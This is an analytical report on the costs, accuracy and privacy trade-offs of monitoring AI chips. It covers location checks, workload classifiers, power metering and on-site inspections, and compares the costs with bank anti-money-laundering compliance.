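Nvidia already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that does part of this verification. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor chip performance across their data centers, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The tool uses server telemetry and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

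The tool is optional for most customers, but cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds outside the United States so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau. It will also continue its own checks at customers' sites. The announcement came three days before chief executive Jensen Huang was due to testify at a Senate hearing on export controls (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026), and while Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported advanced chips.

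Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, at most about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. The new requirement should increase that share, but it is hard to predict how quickly because Nvidia gave no start date or list of the chip models concerned, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) pointed out. Nvidia also didn't explain what would happen to a neocloud that refused, or whether the Bureau would receive data outside its audits. Voltgrid News interprets the requirement as a condition of buying Nvidia's chips, which would give neoclouds a strong reason to comply.

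*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free, so a neocloud's main cost would be staff time. If installation took two weeks of an operations manager's time and upkeep took ten hours a month, the provider would spend $9,440 on installation and about $14,200 a year on upkeep at the Bureau's rates. For a neocloud with 760 H100s, upkeep would cost about $19 per chip per year.

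The tool also changes the technical outlook for halt readiness. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues found no working prototype of hardware-based location tracking, and Nvidia now has a commercial product in the field. This doesn't show that the tool could withstand an owner determined to cheat. Nvidia supplies the software and its customers run it, and neither gains from discovering a missing chip. CSET wants a third party to operate the system to avoid such conflicts of interest.

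### What a location check misses

Pings give only an approximate location. According to press coverage summarized by Voltgrid News, CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart reliably. At 100 km per millisecond of round trip, a timing error of a third of a millisecond shifts the distance limit by 20 miles. Researchers have more often achieved errors of around 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States, according to the technical note. This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but borders such as the one between North and South Korea would require many more landmarks nearby.

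Deliberate interference makes location estimates less accurate. In one study that IAPS cites, attackers who selectively delayed signals moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In another, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimate by about 700 km.

A halt would require more precise locations than export control does. Officials who order a particular cluster to power down need to know which building it is in, and a ping can only confirm that the registered address is plausible. IAPS suggests that placing several landmarks in each city of interest might allow checks on individual data centers. But this would significantly raise the cost of the network, and a rival could more easily tamper with landmarks on its own territory.

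Fleet Intelligence also has a gap with older chips. It relies on attestation that Nvidia supports only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, Voltgrid News reports. In the earlier example of a Scandinavian neocloud, 420 of the 570 chips rented to Chinese-owned customers were H100s or H200s, from the generation before Blackwell, so the tool could not securely verify most of them. IAPS thought the H100's security features could probably support location checks. If so, Nvidia might be able to close part of the gap with new firmware, but a smuggler who already has the chips would have no reason to install it.

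Chips that are switched off or disconnected cannot respond to pings. Avellar notes that pings offer little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Some data centers also keep their machines permanently off the internet for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, points to periodic on-site audits for these sites. They probably include military clusters, which would especially interest a government trying to verify a rival's halt. A good registry would at least let officials identify which chips were not responding, though many would turn out to be spares or broken.

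Even a perfectly accurate check would locate a chip without identifying its user. Pings would correctly place all 570 of the Scandinavian chips in Norway and Sweden, but would not show that their users were three companies with Chinese parents. The technical note explicitly excludes such remote use from its scope. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, considers the lack of detail an advantage, and told AI Frontiers that a ping would reveal nothing about what the customer is doing with the chip. Fleet Intelligence's telemetry may reveal more.

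## What does it cost to check what the chips are used for?

In the Scandinavian example, the provider knows that the 300 H100s rented to the video-sharing company are in Norway and that the company's parent is in China. It does not know whether those chips are choosing which videos to show or training a new model, and the answer may decide whether it needs a license. An H100 can train a model, run a finished one or simulate the weather. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that registering and locating chips is not enough unless the regulator also understands what they are doing.

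A workload check also shows what kind of job the chips are running and how large it is, which a government would need to know if a halt covered only training. Collecting the data is cheap. Interpreting it and following up on mistakes costs more, as does placing people and instruments in the data center when the provider's own account is not enough.

### From declaration to follow-up

Heim and colleagues, in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe how a compute provider could classify its customers' workloads:

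1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model within a reasonable time and budget. Providers tend to specialize, so the list may be short.
2. It collects usage data from known jobs on each configuration, perhaps together with other providers, and uses the data to set thresholds or train a classifier.
3. It verifies the identity of any customer who wants one of these configurations, and asks what the customer intends to run.
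4. It runs the classifier on the customer's jobs and compares the result with the declaration.
5. Its staff follow up the cases in which the classifier is unsure or the two disagree.

The fourth step needs little new data. Providers already have billing records, and they track power consumption and network traffic to keep their clusters working properly. Some also record how busy each chip and its memory are. They normally cannot inspect the customer's code or data, but this kind of classification does not require it. A frontier training run should stand out because it keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy and the machines exchange data in regular patterns.

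Heim and colleagues suggest that providers follow up by asking customers for an explanation, as banks do after a suspicious transaction. Common sense also helps to spot implausible claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

Storing the logs costs very little. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine telemetry measurements per chip, taken once a second, which at four bytes each comes to about 1.1 gigabytes per chip per year. A neocloud with 760 H100s would accumulate about 860 gigabytes in a year, and keeping them for another year would cost about $200 at an assumed storage price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month. Taking the measurements does not noticeably slow the customer's job, but Rahman and Tajdari report that another team's classifier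 relied on a detailed profiling tool that added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. That would stretch a one-day job to between 13 and 54 days.

Engineers cost much more than storage, and the provider needs them permanently because, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, classifiers have to keep up with changes in hardware, software and algorithms. If the updates took two full-time engineers at the $118 an hour used earlier for an operations manager, the provider would pay about $491,000 a year. That is nearly 4% of the $13.3 million that 760 H100s would earn in rent, but a negligible share of a large cloud company's revenue, so pooling data and classifiers would help small providers most.

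The customer's paperwork depends on what it has to declare. A single declaration for a whole cluster is one form, but a research team that keeps changing its experiments would have to file repeatedly if every large job needed its own declaration.

### What the accuracy figures measure

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 monitoring and enforcement mechanisms by technical feasibility. Ansari considers workload classification ready for use with cooperative customers and cites classifiers that reached 95% accuracy "in identifying AI training", but the research behind that figure did not test how well classifiers identify AI training.

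Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, ran and labeled 3,430 jobs on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology cluster, using Nvidia V100s, which are two generations older than the H100. The challenge was to identify from telemetry which neural network each job was training, such as an image-recognition network or a language model. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised the best accuracy on this task to just over 95%. Their result suggests that telemetry contains a lot of information about a job, but it cannot show how often a classifier would mistake a climate model for AI training, because every job in the dataset was AI training.

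Heim and colleagues also urge caution about such studies because researchers who run the jobs themselves tend to use standard software and datasets on few hardware configurations, whereas a cloud company's customers are more varied. They warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari, whose results are more relevant, recorded 1,404 runs of AI training, inference and other work, including scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, on nine GPU models from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the rest. Its average accuracy was 97.6% on ordinary kinds of workload that were new to it. That figure is probably the better guide for a provider, whose customers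 keep bringing new software. Accuracy can fall much further when a customer disguises a workload.

These rates apply to 30-second windows of telemetry, and a day-long job contains 2,880 of them. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows in a harmless job, it would produce about 88 false alarms in a day. A provider would therefore wait for a run of flagged windows before acting. This works well against random errors, but if a harmless job resembles training throughout, the classifier could flag it every time the customer runs it.

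### Why most alerts could be false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alerts when the jobs it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs a month, and 100 of them are large training runs that it must report. If its classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of job, it will flag 95 of the 100 reportable runs, but also 495 of the other 9,900 jobs. Only 16% of its 590 alerts will be correct.

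The result depends heavily on how many jobs the provider puts through the classifier and how many of them are reportable:

| Jobs checked | Reportable | Classifier | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 95% right on both kinds | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 100 | Rahman and Tajdari's rates, applied to whole jobs | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 (small jobs excluded) | 100 | 95% right on both kinds | 95 | 45 | 68% |
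| 10,000 | 1 | 95% right on both kinds | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |

Excluding small jobs improves the result far more than switching to the better classifier, which is why Heim and colleagues' process begins with a list of hardware configurations. Billing records are enough to rule out customers with too few chip-hours for a reportable run. The last row may be more realistic for a threshold as high as 10^26 operations, which few developers reach. At that threshold, a provider would be foolish to rely on the classifier without first filtering by size.

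If each alert took an operations manager four hours to resolve, at a cost of $472, the 590 alerts would cost about $278,000 a month, or $3.3 million a year. Excluding the small jobs would leave 140 alerts a month and reduce the cost to about $793,000 a year.

Delays could cost more than staff. A job on 760 H100s uses about $36,500 worth of computing a day at $2 per chip-hour. If all 45 wrongly flagged jobs were this size and the provider suspended each for a day, customers would lose $1.6 million worth of computing a month. Standing monitoring does not require suspensions, because the provider can investigate while a job runs if no halt is in force. During a halt, officials would probably want flagged jobs stopped before they are investigated, which would make the same false alerts much more expensive.

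The provider can also adjust how readily the classifier raises an alert. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer runs, while a cloud company would prefer to leave legitimate customers alone. A rule that required classification without setting acceptable error rates would leave this choice to the provider.

### Power metering

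A provider's classification of workloads is hard to trust when the provider is also an AI developer, as Google and SpaceX are. Chip telemetry is hard to trust too, because the operator controls the software that reads it. Protecting the readings would take tamper-resistant hardware. A regulator could instead install its own meter on the data center's power supply.

Total energy use gives a rough idea of scale. On the figures used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, or 88 gigawatt-hours at 1.25 kilowatts per chip before networking and cooling. An operator that honestly reports a tenth of that energy use for its H100s cannot have completed such a run. But a site that did use 88 gigawatt-hours might have been doing other work. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modeling,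 which can also keep thousands of chips busy for long periods. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a power reading only weakly limits how much computing could have been done, because different work can draw the same power.

Power meters that take readings more often are better at detecting AI training. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Inference usually has no such steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data center's power supply and looked for this rhythm in five-minute recordings. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, at a false-alarm rate of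 1%. With a meter that averaged its readings over a full second, it detected only about a third, so an ordinary billing meter may be no use for this purpose.

Ansari wrote in April that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. The October simulation gives one, but only for distinguishing training from simulated inference. The meter detects a rhythm in power use that other work can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues mention bulk processing of stored requests by a finished model, and non-AI programs that repeat a similar cycle. A weather simulation whose machines calculate and exchange results in step might look much the same. Nobody has yet tested the method on measurements from a real multi-GPU facility.

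The equipment should be a minor expense for a facility, which would need only one meter. At two readings per second, a year's data would be about 63 million readings, which would fit on a memory stick. Most of the cost would again come from the alarms. A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording means about three false alarms a day at every site. In simulation, combining each day's recordings solved most of this problem, with only three false alarms in 2,000 days without a large training run. It would not help with legitimate jobs that have the rhythm. Someone would have to identify those by asking the operator or visiting the site.

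Power measurements can identify training much more reliably when taken from a chip's own cables than from the building's supply. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took 10 million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen.

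The extra detail is expensive. At two bytes per reading, Gargiulo and Kulp's probe would produce 1.7 terabytes a day for one chip. They found that accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one reading in 256, but that would still produce about 2.5 terabytes per chip per year. Storing that much for 760 chips would cost roughly $450,000 a year, against $200 for ordinary telemetry, so a practical system would have to analyze the readings on site and discard most of them. Somebody also has to make and install the probes. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise verification might need a sensor on every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices worldwide. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise. The neocloud, with four servers to a rack, would need 760 sensors to cover every chip or 24 to cover every rack.

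The probe can also test directly whether a chip is doing its declared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded what an H200's permitted work looked like and then flagged anything different. The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A crude extrapolation to 760 chips gives about 2,000 false alarms a day, although a monitor that grouped the chips working on the same job would raise far fewer. The estimate is very uncertain because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the test. Using a recording from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days, so inspectors would have to record each permitted workload over several sessions. They would also have to investigate each alarm, because undeclared work might be an innocent mistake.

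### Inspectors in the data center

Gargiulo and Kulp expect their method to need physical access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring by the regulator. An inspector cannot tell what a rack of H100s is computing by looking at it, so the purpose of routine inspection is to make the other evidence trustworthy. Inspectors can count chips, take measurements, check the meters for tampering, and compare the operator's logs with its declarations. Baker and colleagues suggest routinely checking a random sample of the monitoring devices, which would be enough to deter tampering without opening every server.

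Each visit also takes up the operator's staff time. Baker and colleagues recommend that representatives of the inspected side accompany the inspectors at all times, as in nuclear arms control. Suppose three inspectors spend a 40-hour week at a site with two escorts, and travel costs $3,000 per inspector. At $118 an hour for each person, the visit costs about $32,600, including $9,440 that the operator pays for the escorts. Four visits a year would cost about $130,000 per site.

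Security clearance may limit the number of inspectors more than pay does. Some data centers run defense or intelligence work, and a national regulator would need cleared staff, recruited well before any crisis, to enter the areas where it is done. Inspectors from a rival state would not get clearance, so the operator would have to keep classified work in an area closed to them and find another way to show that no forbidden training was happening there.

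Inspections can also interrupt customers' work. If inspectors switched off five of the neocloud's 95 servers for eight hours, the lost computing would be worth only $640. But the chips in a large training run depend on one another, so removing five servers could stop the whole job unless the operator had spares ready. Stopping all 760 chips for eight hours would waste about $12,200 of computing, and stopping a run on 100,000 chips for that long would waste $1.6 million. Opening servers only during scheduled maintenance would avoid most of this loss, but the operator would then know when to expect inspectors.

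The heavy package would keep two inspectors and an escort on site at all times. Each position takes 8,760 hours a year to staff, or about $1.03 million at the same rate, so the three would cost $3.1 million a year per site. At Colossus 2, which has the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100s, that is about $2 a year per H100 equivalent. At a neocloud with 760 H100s on one site, it is about $4,100 a year per chip, or 23% of the rent.

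## How large is the combined bill, and who pays it?

No official estimate covers a complete monitoring package. The nearest is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate for the bill on location checks for exported chips, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The CBO expects the Bureau of Industry and Security to need ten more employees, who would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. For companies, it concludes only that answering the Bureau's requests for information would cost less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a costly mandate. The true cost could be far lower. The CBO did not estimate the cost of the location checks themselves, because the Bureau would impose them as license conditions, which federal law does not count as mandates.

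The unit costs of the separate checks allow a rougher but fuller estimate, here for three imaginary operators.

| | Large cloud firm | Neocloud | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 500 |
| Sites | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| New accounts to check each year | 100,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Large customers | 1,000 | 40 | 0 |
| Yearly rental value at $2 per chip-hour | $35 billion | $350 million | $8.8 million |

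The university does not rent out its chips, but the same computing would cost it roughly $8.8 million in the cloud. The next table gives the yearly costs. Items marked "assumed" have no published estimate, and most of them are guessed working hours multiplied by the Bureau's 2024 wage rates.

| Yearly cost | Package | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per operator: updating and certifying the identification program | Light | $6,600 to $43,200 | Bureau's estimate |
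| Per operator: record-keeping software | Light | $10,000 to $50,000 | Assumed |
| Per operator: outside audit | Light | $20,000 to $100,000 | Assumed |
| Per operator: keeping the workload classifier current | Middle | $123,000 to $491,000 | Assumed: half an engineer to two engineers |
| Per site: running the location software | Light | $14,200 | Assumed: ten hours a month |
| Per site: inspections | Heavy | $130,000 to $3.1 million | Assumed: four visits a year, or resident inspectors |
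| Per new account | Light | $39 | Bureau's estimate |
| Per large customer | Light | $7,860 | Assumed: 60 hours |
| Per chip: registry entries and location queries | Light | $2 to $10 | Assumed: one to five minutes |
| Per chip: following up workload alerts | Middle | $5 to $47 | Assumed: 10 to 100 alerts per 1,000 chips, four hours each |
| Per chip: power sensors | Heavy | $6 to $200 | Assumed: $1,000 per sensor, lasting five years, on each rack or each chip |

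Each package includes the costs of the lighter ones. The total yearly bills are as follows, with the share of rental value in brackets.

| Package | Large cloud firm | Neocloud | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $16 to $33 million (0.05 to 0.09%) | $430,000 to $740,000 (0.1 to 0.2%) | $56,000 to $216,000 (0.6 to 2.5%) |
| Middle | $26 to $127 million (0.07 to 0.4%) | $640,000 to $2.2 million (0.2 to 0.6%) | $181,000 to $731,000 (2 to 8%) |
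| Heavy | $44 to $651 million (0.1 to 1.9%) | $1.0 to $12.4 million (0.3 to 3.5%) | $314,000 to $3.9 million (4 to 45%) |

Set-up would add about $36,000 per operator in the first year. The largest part is $15,730 for teaching foreign resellers the rules, a figure from the Bureau's January 2024 proposal (Federal Register, 2024). An operator with foreign resellers would also spend $4,100 to $11,000 a year processing reports.

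The heavy package has the widest range because its cost depends on two choices that no regulator has made. At the large cloud firm, a sensor on every chip accounts for $400 million of the $651 million, and resident inspectors for another $124 million.

If the large firm keeps pace with the 3.3-fold yearly growth in world computing capacity, it will buy about 1.4 million of its 2 million chips in 2026, for $43 billion at the 2025 price. The light package would cost less than 0.1% of that sum, and even the most expensive heavy package would cost 1.5%. The firm's full capital budget is larger because it also covers buildings, power and networking.

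Worldwide, the light package would cost $240 million to $450 million a year, the middle package $0.4 billion to $1.6 billion, and the heavy package $0.6 billion to $8.3 billion. These estimates assume that the five largest owners hold 71% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count and pay the large firm's cost per chip, while all other owners pay the neocloud's.

Governments would presumably pay the inspectors, whose wages make up two-thirds of the cost of a resident team. The operators would pay most of the rest, and those with customers would try to recover it from them. The neocloud could cover its highest bill for light monitoring by charging 0.4 cents more per chip-hour, and its highest bill for heavy monitoring by charging 7 cents more. The university has no customers to charge, so it would pay from its research budget.

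### Fixed costs and small operators

Lawyers, software, audits and classifiers cost much the same whether an operator has 500 chips or 20,000. Under the middle package, these fixed costs are $159,000 to $684,000 a year. That is $319 to $1,368 per chip at the university, $8 to $34 at the neocloud, and 8 to 34 cents at the large firm. A real cloud giant would need more lawyers than this assumes, but multiplying its fixed costs by ten would add at most about $6 million a year.

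On the highest middle estimates, the neocloud pays $45 more per chip than the large firm, or about half a cent per chip-hour. A difference that small would rarely decide which provider a customer chooses.

Requiring permission can affect competition much more than paperwork does. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which capped chip exports to most countries but let approved companies exceed the caps. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before firms had to comply. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, called the rule "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. To be approved, a company had to meet 19 certification and policy requirements and get the consent of four government departments. Companies with most of their computing in the United States and its close allies were the most likely to succeed.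 But Patel and colleagues expected the largest neoclouds to be mostly unaffected and Oracle to lose the most, because too much of Oracle's planned capacity was in restricted countries. The rule's effect would therefore have depended more on where a company had built than on its size.

Nvidia's new tracking requirement also imposes a cost on foreign neoclouds that American neoclouds of the same size don't bear.

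### Do size thresholds protect them?

A common reply is that rules can exempt small operators. Existing rules and proposals differ widely on such exemptions. Both operators in the table are assumed to be American and to use H100s.

| Measure | Threshold | Does it reach the neocloud? | Does it reach the university? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification, proposed January 2024 | None | Yes | Only if it rents out computing |
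| Reports on large clusters, proposed September 2024 | 50,000 to 100,000 H100s | No | No |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | About 760 H100s serving customers based in China or other listed countries | Depends on its customers | No |
| Draft halt treaty | 16 H100s | Yes | Yes |

The Bureau considered exempting small firms from customer identification but decided against it, arguing that malicious customers could use an unregulated provider to attack everyone else. Providers could still fit their identification programs to their size, and a company that only resold another provider's computing could adopt that provider's program.

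The September 2024 proposal shows that a high threshold can work. The Bureau certified in the Federal Register that the rule would have no significant impact on small entities. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still objected to the burden of quarterly reports and asked for annual ones.

Keeping a threshold high is harder. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a discussion among export-control specialists about customers who split a job across ten clusters. To catch them, a regulator might have to set the threshold ten times lower, which would expose academics and start-ups to more logging and identity checks. A tenfold cut to the September 2024 cluster threshold would lower it to between 5,000 and 10,000 H100s, which would include the neocloud but still exempt the university. Some of the specialists thought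 that well-designed thresholds could stay narrow, because ordinary research uses orders of magnitude less computing than frontier training.

That margin shrinks with time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a threshold of 50,000 to 100,000 H100s would have to fall below 500 within five years to keep catching models of the same ability. Fewer chips also fit under a threshold fixed in processing performance as chips improve. Patel and colleagues point out that the diffusion rule let a buyer import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, but fewer than 500 of Nvidia's newer GB300s.

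Thresholds can therefore spare small operators under the light package, at least for some years. They help less under a regime designed to enforce a halt, because the draft treaty's limit is meant to catch small clusters. A university under such a regime would do better to move its machines into a large monitored facility. If 50,000 chips shared one resident team, the share for 500 chips would be about $31,000 a year instead of $3.1 million, but the university would give up control of its own site.

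### Delay, lost customers, liability and attacks

Neither the Bureau nor the CBO estimated the cost of delay. According to CSET's summary of a Bloomberg article with analysis by Feldgoise, staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks at the Bureau could slow exports of AI chips. If 1,000 of its chips stood idle for 30 days while a customer waited for clearance, the neocloud would lose $1.4 million in rent, about twice the highest light bill for the whole year. When chips are scarce, however, it could rent them to someone else in the meantime and lose very little.

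Lost customers could cost even more. Losing 1% of its rent would cost the neocloud $3.5 million a year, more than its highest middle bill. The evidence that customers would leave is mainly predictions. According to Transformer, Nvidia worries that tracking would weaken overseas customers' trust and threaten its market share. Industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association told Congress that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were "burdensome". Nvidia and these groups have sales to protect, but Tang and Tran, who do not, also think demand could move to non-American providers, or that customers could buy their own chips instead of renting.

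The new remote-access rule makes leaving American providers less attractive, because it applies to advanced American chips even when a foreign provider runs them. A Chinese-owned company that moved from an American provider to a Malaysian one would still count toward the threshold if the Malaysian provider used those chips. The company could avoid the checks by switching to Chinese hardware, but that is in short supply.

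Firms would probably pay little in fines. The CBO expects the Chip Security Act to expose very few additional people to penalties, and to raise less than $500,000 from them over ten years. Fear of penalties may matter more, judging by banking. In a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, 40 of 86 banks that served money-transfer companies had closed at least one such account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons connected with money laundering (GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019)). A cautious neocloud might likewise drop foreign customers whose ownership is hard to trace. Small foreign customers would be the easiest to refuse, because the full 60-hour check on a customer renting a single eight-chip server would cost as much as the first 20 days' rent.

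Monitoring could also create new openings for attackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location checks would add vulnerabilities to the chips and put the systems that depend on them at risk. In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill does not require a kill switch or any function that would hinder a chip. This answers the fear that a hacker could use a mandatory switch to turn chips off remotely, but it doesn't rule out a flaw in the location software or the theft of the records. Neither group estimates how likely an attack is or what one would cost. The Bureau called the information it planned to collect from AI developers "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to store it.

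### What banks spend, and the results

American banks have decades of experience monitoring their customers for the government. The Bank Secrecy Act requires them to verify identities, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

The best-known figures for the cost of financial-crime compliance come from surveys for LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools. Forrester's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance*, based on answers from 160 decision-makers in 2023, puts the yearly cost at $59 billion in the United States and $2 billion in Canada. Finextra's *Compliance costs for financial institutions reaches $206.1 billion* gives the worldwide figure. Even the most expensive heavy package for AI chips would cost about 4% of that worldwide figure. But both totals extrapolate from a small number of respondents to an entire industry, and they cover financial crime in general.

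Better official figures may be coming. In April 2026 the US Treasury was still asking for comments on a voluntary survey of compliance costs that would begin with money-services businesses (Orrick's *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026)). Bank regulators have been collecting similar information from banks (Mayer Brown 2025).

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the most useful source for now, examined the 2018 costs of 11 banks in detail. Each bank spent between about $14,000 and $21 million. The cost was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Eleven banks cannot represent the whole industry, but the pattern is plausible. Banking Exchange reports a similar gap in one survey of the cost of all regulation, which was almost 10% of non-interest expenses at the smallest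 community banks and 5% at the largest.

In the light case, the university's monitoring bill is 0.6 to 2.5% of rental value, close to the small banks' 2%, while the large cloud firm's is far below the large banks' share. Banks handle many small customers, and identity checks and reports made up more than half of their compliance costs. A large cloud firm's monitoring costs are small next to the price of its hardware.

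The GAO figures also help test the bill's assumptions. Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks* reports that banks paid an average of $15 to check a new account, with a range of $5 to $44, so the Bureau's figure of $39 for a cloud account looks reasonable. The assumed fixed costs may be too high for the smallest operators. One bank met all its duties for $14,000, less than half of the lowest fixed cost in the light package, which suggests that small institutions find ways to do less. They don't always do enough, though. Regulators cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations each year from 2015 to 2018, although few of the violations involved weaknesses in the compliance program itself.

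Investigators do use the reports that banks send them. More than 72% of the staff GAO surveyed at six federal law-enforcement agencies had used them between 2015 and 2018, most often to find new suspects or expand an existing case. Agencies with direct access to the report database searched it for about 133,000 cases in 2018.

Monitoring can generate hundreds of alerts for each report filed. Napier AI, which sells monitoring software, cites a GAO example in which a large community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and reported nine. At the four hours per alert assumed for cloud providers, the reviews would have cost $3.3 million, so the bank must have dismissed most alerts much faster. Cloud providers might learn to do the same, which would bring the cost of the middle package closer to its lower estimate.

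Doubling the dollar thresholds for bank reports would have cut reports of large cash transactions by 65% in 2018 and reports of suspicious activity by 21%. Law-enforcement agencies told GAO they worried about losing intelligence. An AI regulator would face the same trade-off between fewer reports and more intelligence whenever it considered raising a threshold to spare small operators.

It is much harder to say whether the system reduces money laundering, because nobody knows how much criminals would launder without the checks. In Britain, financial firms spend £38.3 billion a year on compliance and criminals still launder at least £36 billion, according to Oxford Economics, but comparing the two amounts shows little about whether the checks work.

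Cloud monitoring has the same difficulty. The Bureau admitted it lacked the data to value the benefits of its January 2024 proposal, and ITIF doubted that the costs were justified when the government had published so little about the threat. The Chip Security Act would at least require the Bureau to report to Congress on how well the new security mechanisms work.

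## What would monitoring reveal about customers?

The records that reveal a smuggler or a secret training run also describe thousands of lawful customers. Much of this information is dull, but some of it would be very valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. A customer's exposure depends on which records the monitors collect and who can read them.

### What each record gives away

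The light package is the cheapest of the three but gathers most of the personal information, because ownership records contain the most personal data. In their proposal for customer checks, Egan and Heim suggest that providers might collect the full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number of a company's key staff and beneficial owners. For the company itself, the sensitive fact is usually who owns it. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers have Chinese owners, which is the kind of connection the checks are supposed to find. The same checks would also reveal a start-up's silent investor or an unannounced change of owner.

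Chip-hours show how large a project is and when it runs. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 32,000 H100s for three months, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations, costs about $140 million. A rival who saw that bill would know roughly what it would cost to match the model. If the rental then dropped sharply, the rival could guess that training had finished and a release was near. Sastry and colleagues note that frontier developers increasingly keep their training compute secret, and that only a select group of employees may know some of the details regulators want.

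A chip's location reveals little about a customer who rents it, because the building belongs to the provider. Disclosure matters more to organizations that own their chips and want to keep a project quiet. The location may reveal a link to a government, as in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. In a complete registry, 5,000 chips at a remote address with no commercial tenant might indicate a military program. Exempting secret sites would not fully solve the problem, since a list of exempt addresses would be just as informative. A registry would reveal less about the largest civilian sites, which are already visible from space.

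A power meter that can detect a training run can also show when the run started and stopped, and a long interruption might mean something went wrong. Even the CAIS Action Fund, which supports location checks, accepts that power patterns could reveal training schedules.

Telemetry from individual chips can also hint at what a customer is building. The classifiers that researchers tested on the MIT cluster show that ordinary operating data can reveal a model's general design. They could only choose among networks included in their training, so a new design would be harder to recognize. Job logs can reveal a customer's work without a classifier, because they typically record who started a job, when it ran and the program's name, which may identify a disease, a client or a weapon if it was chosen carelessly.

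Network traffic shows how much data moves, when, and between which addresses, even when the content is encrypted. Since people use chatbots mostly while they are awake, the daily pattern of traffic hints at which countries a product's users live in. Growth in traffic shows how well the product is doing. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed in 2024 that the sizes of a chatbot's encrypted packets could often reveal the topic of a private conversation. Traffic can also make innocent customers look suspicious. Egan and Heim list large data flows to or from a country of concern as a possible sign of a high-risk customer, but a university with a research partner in Shanghai might well have such flows.

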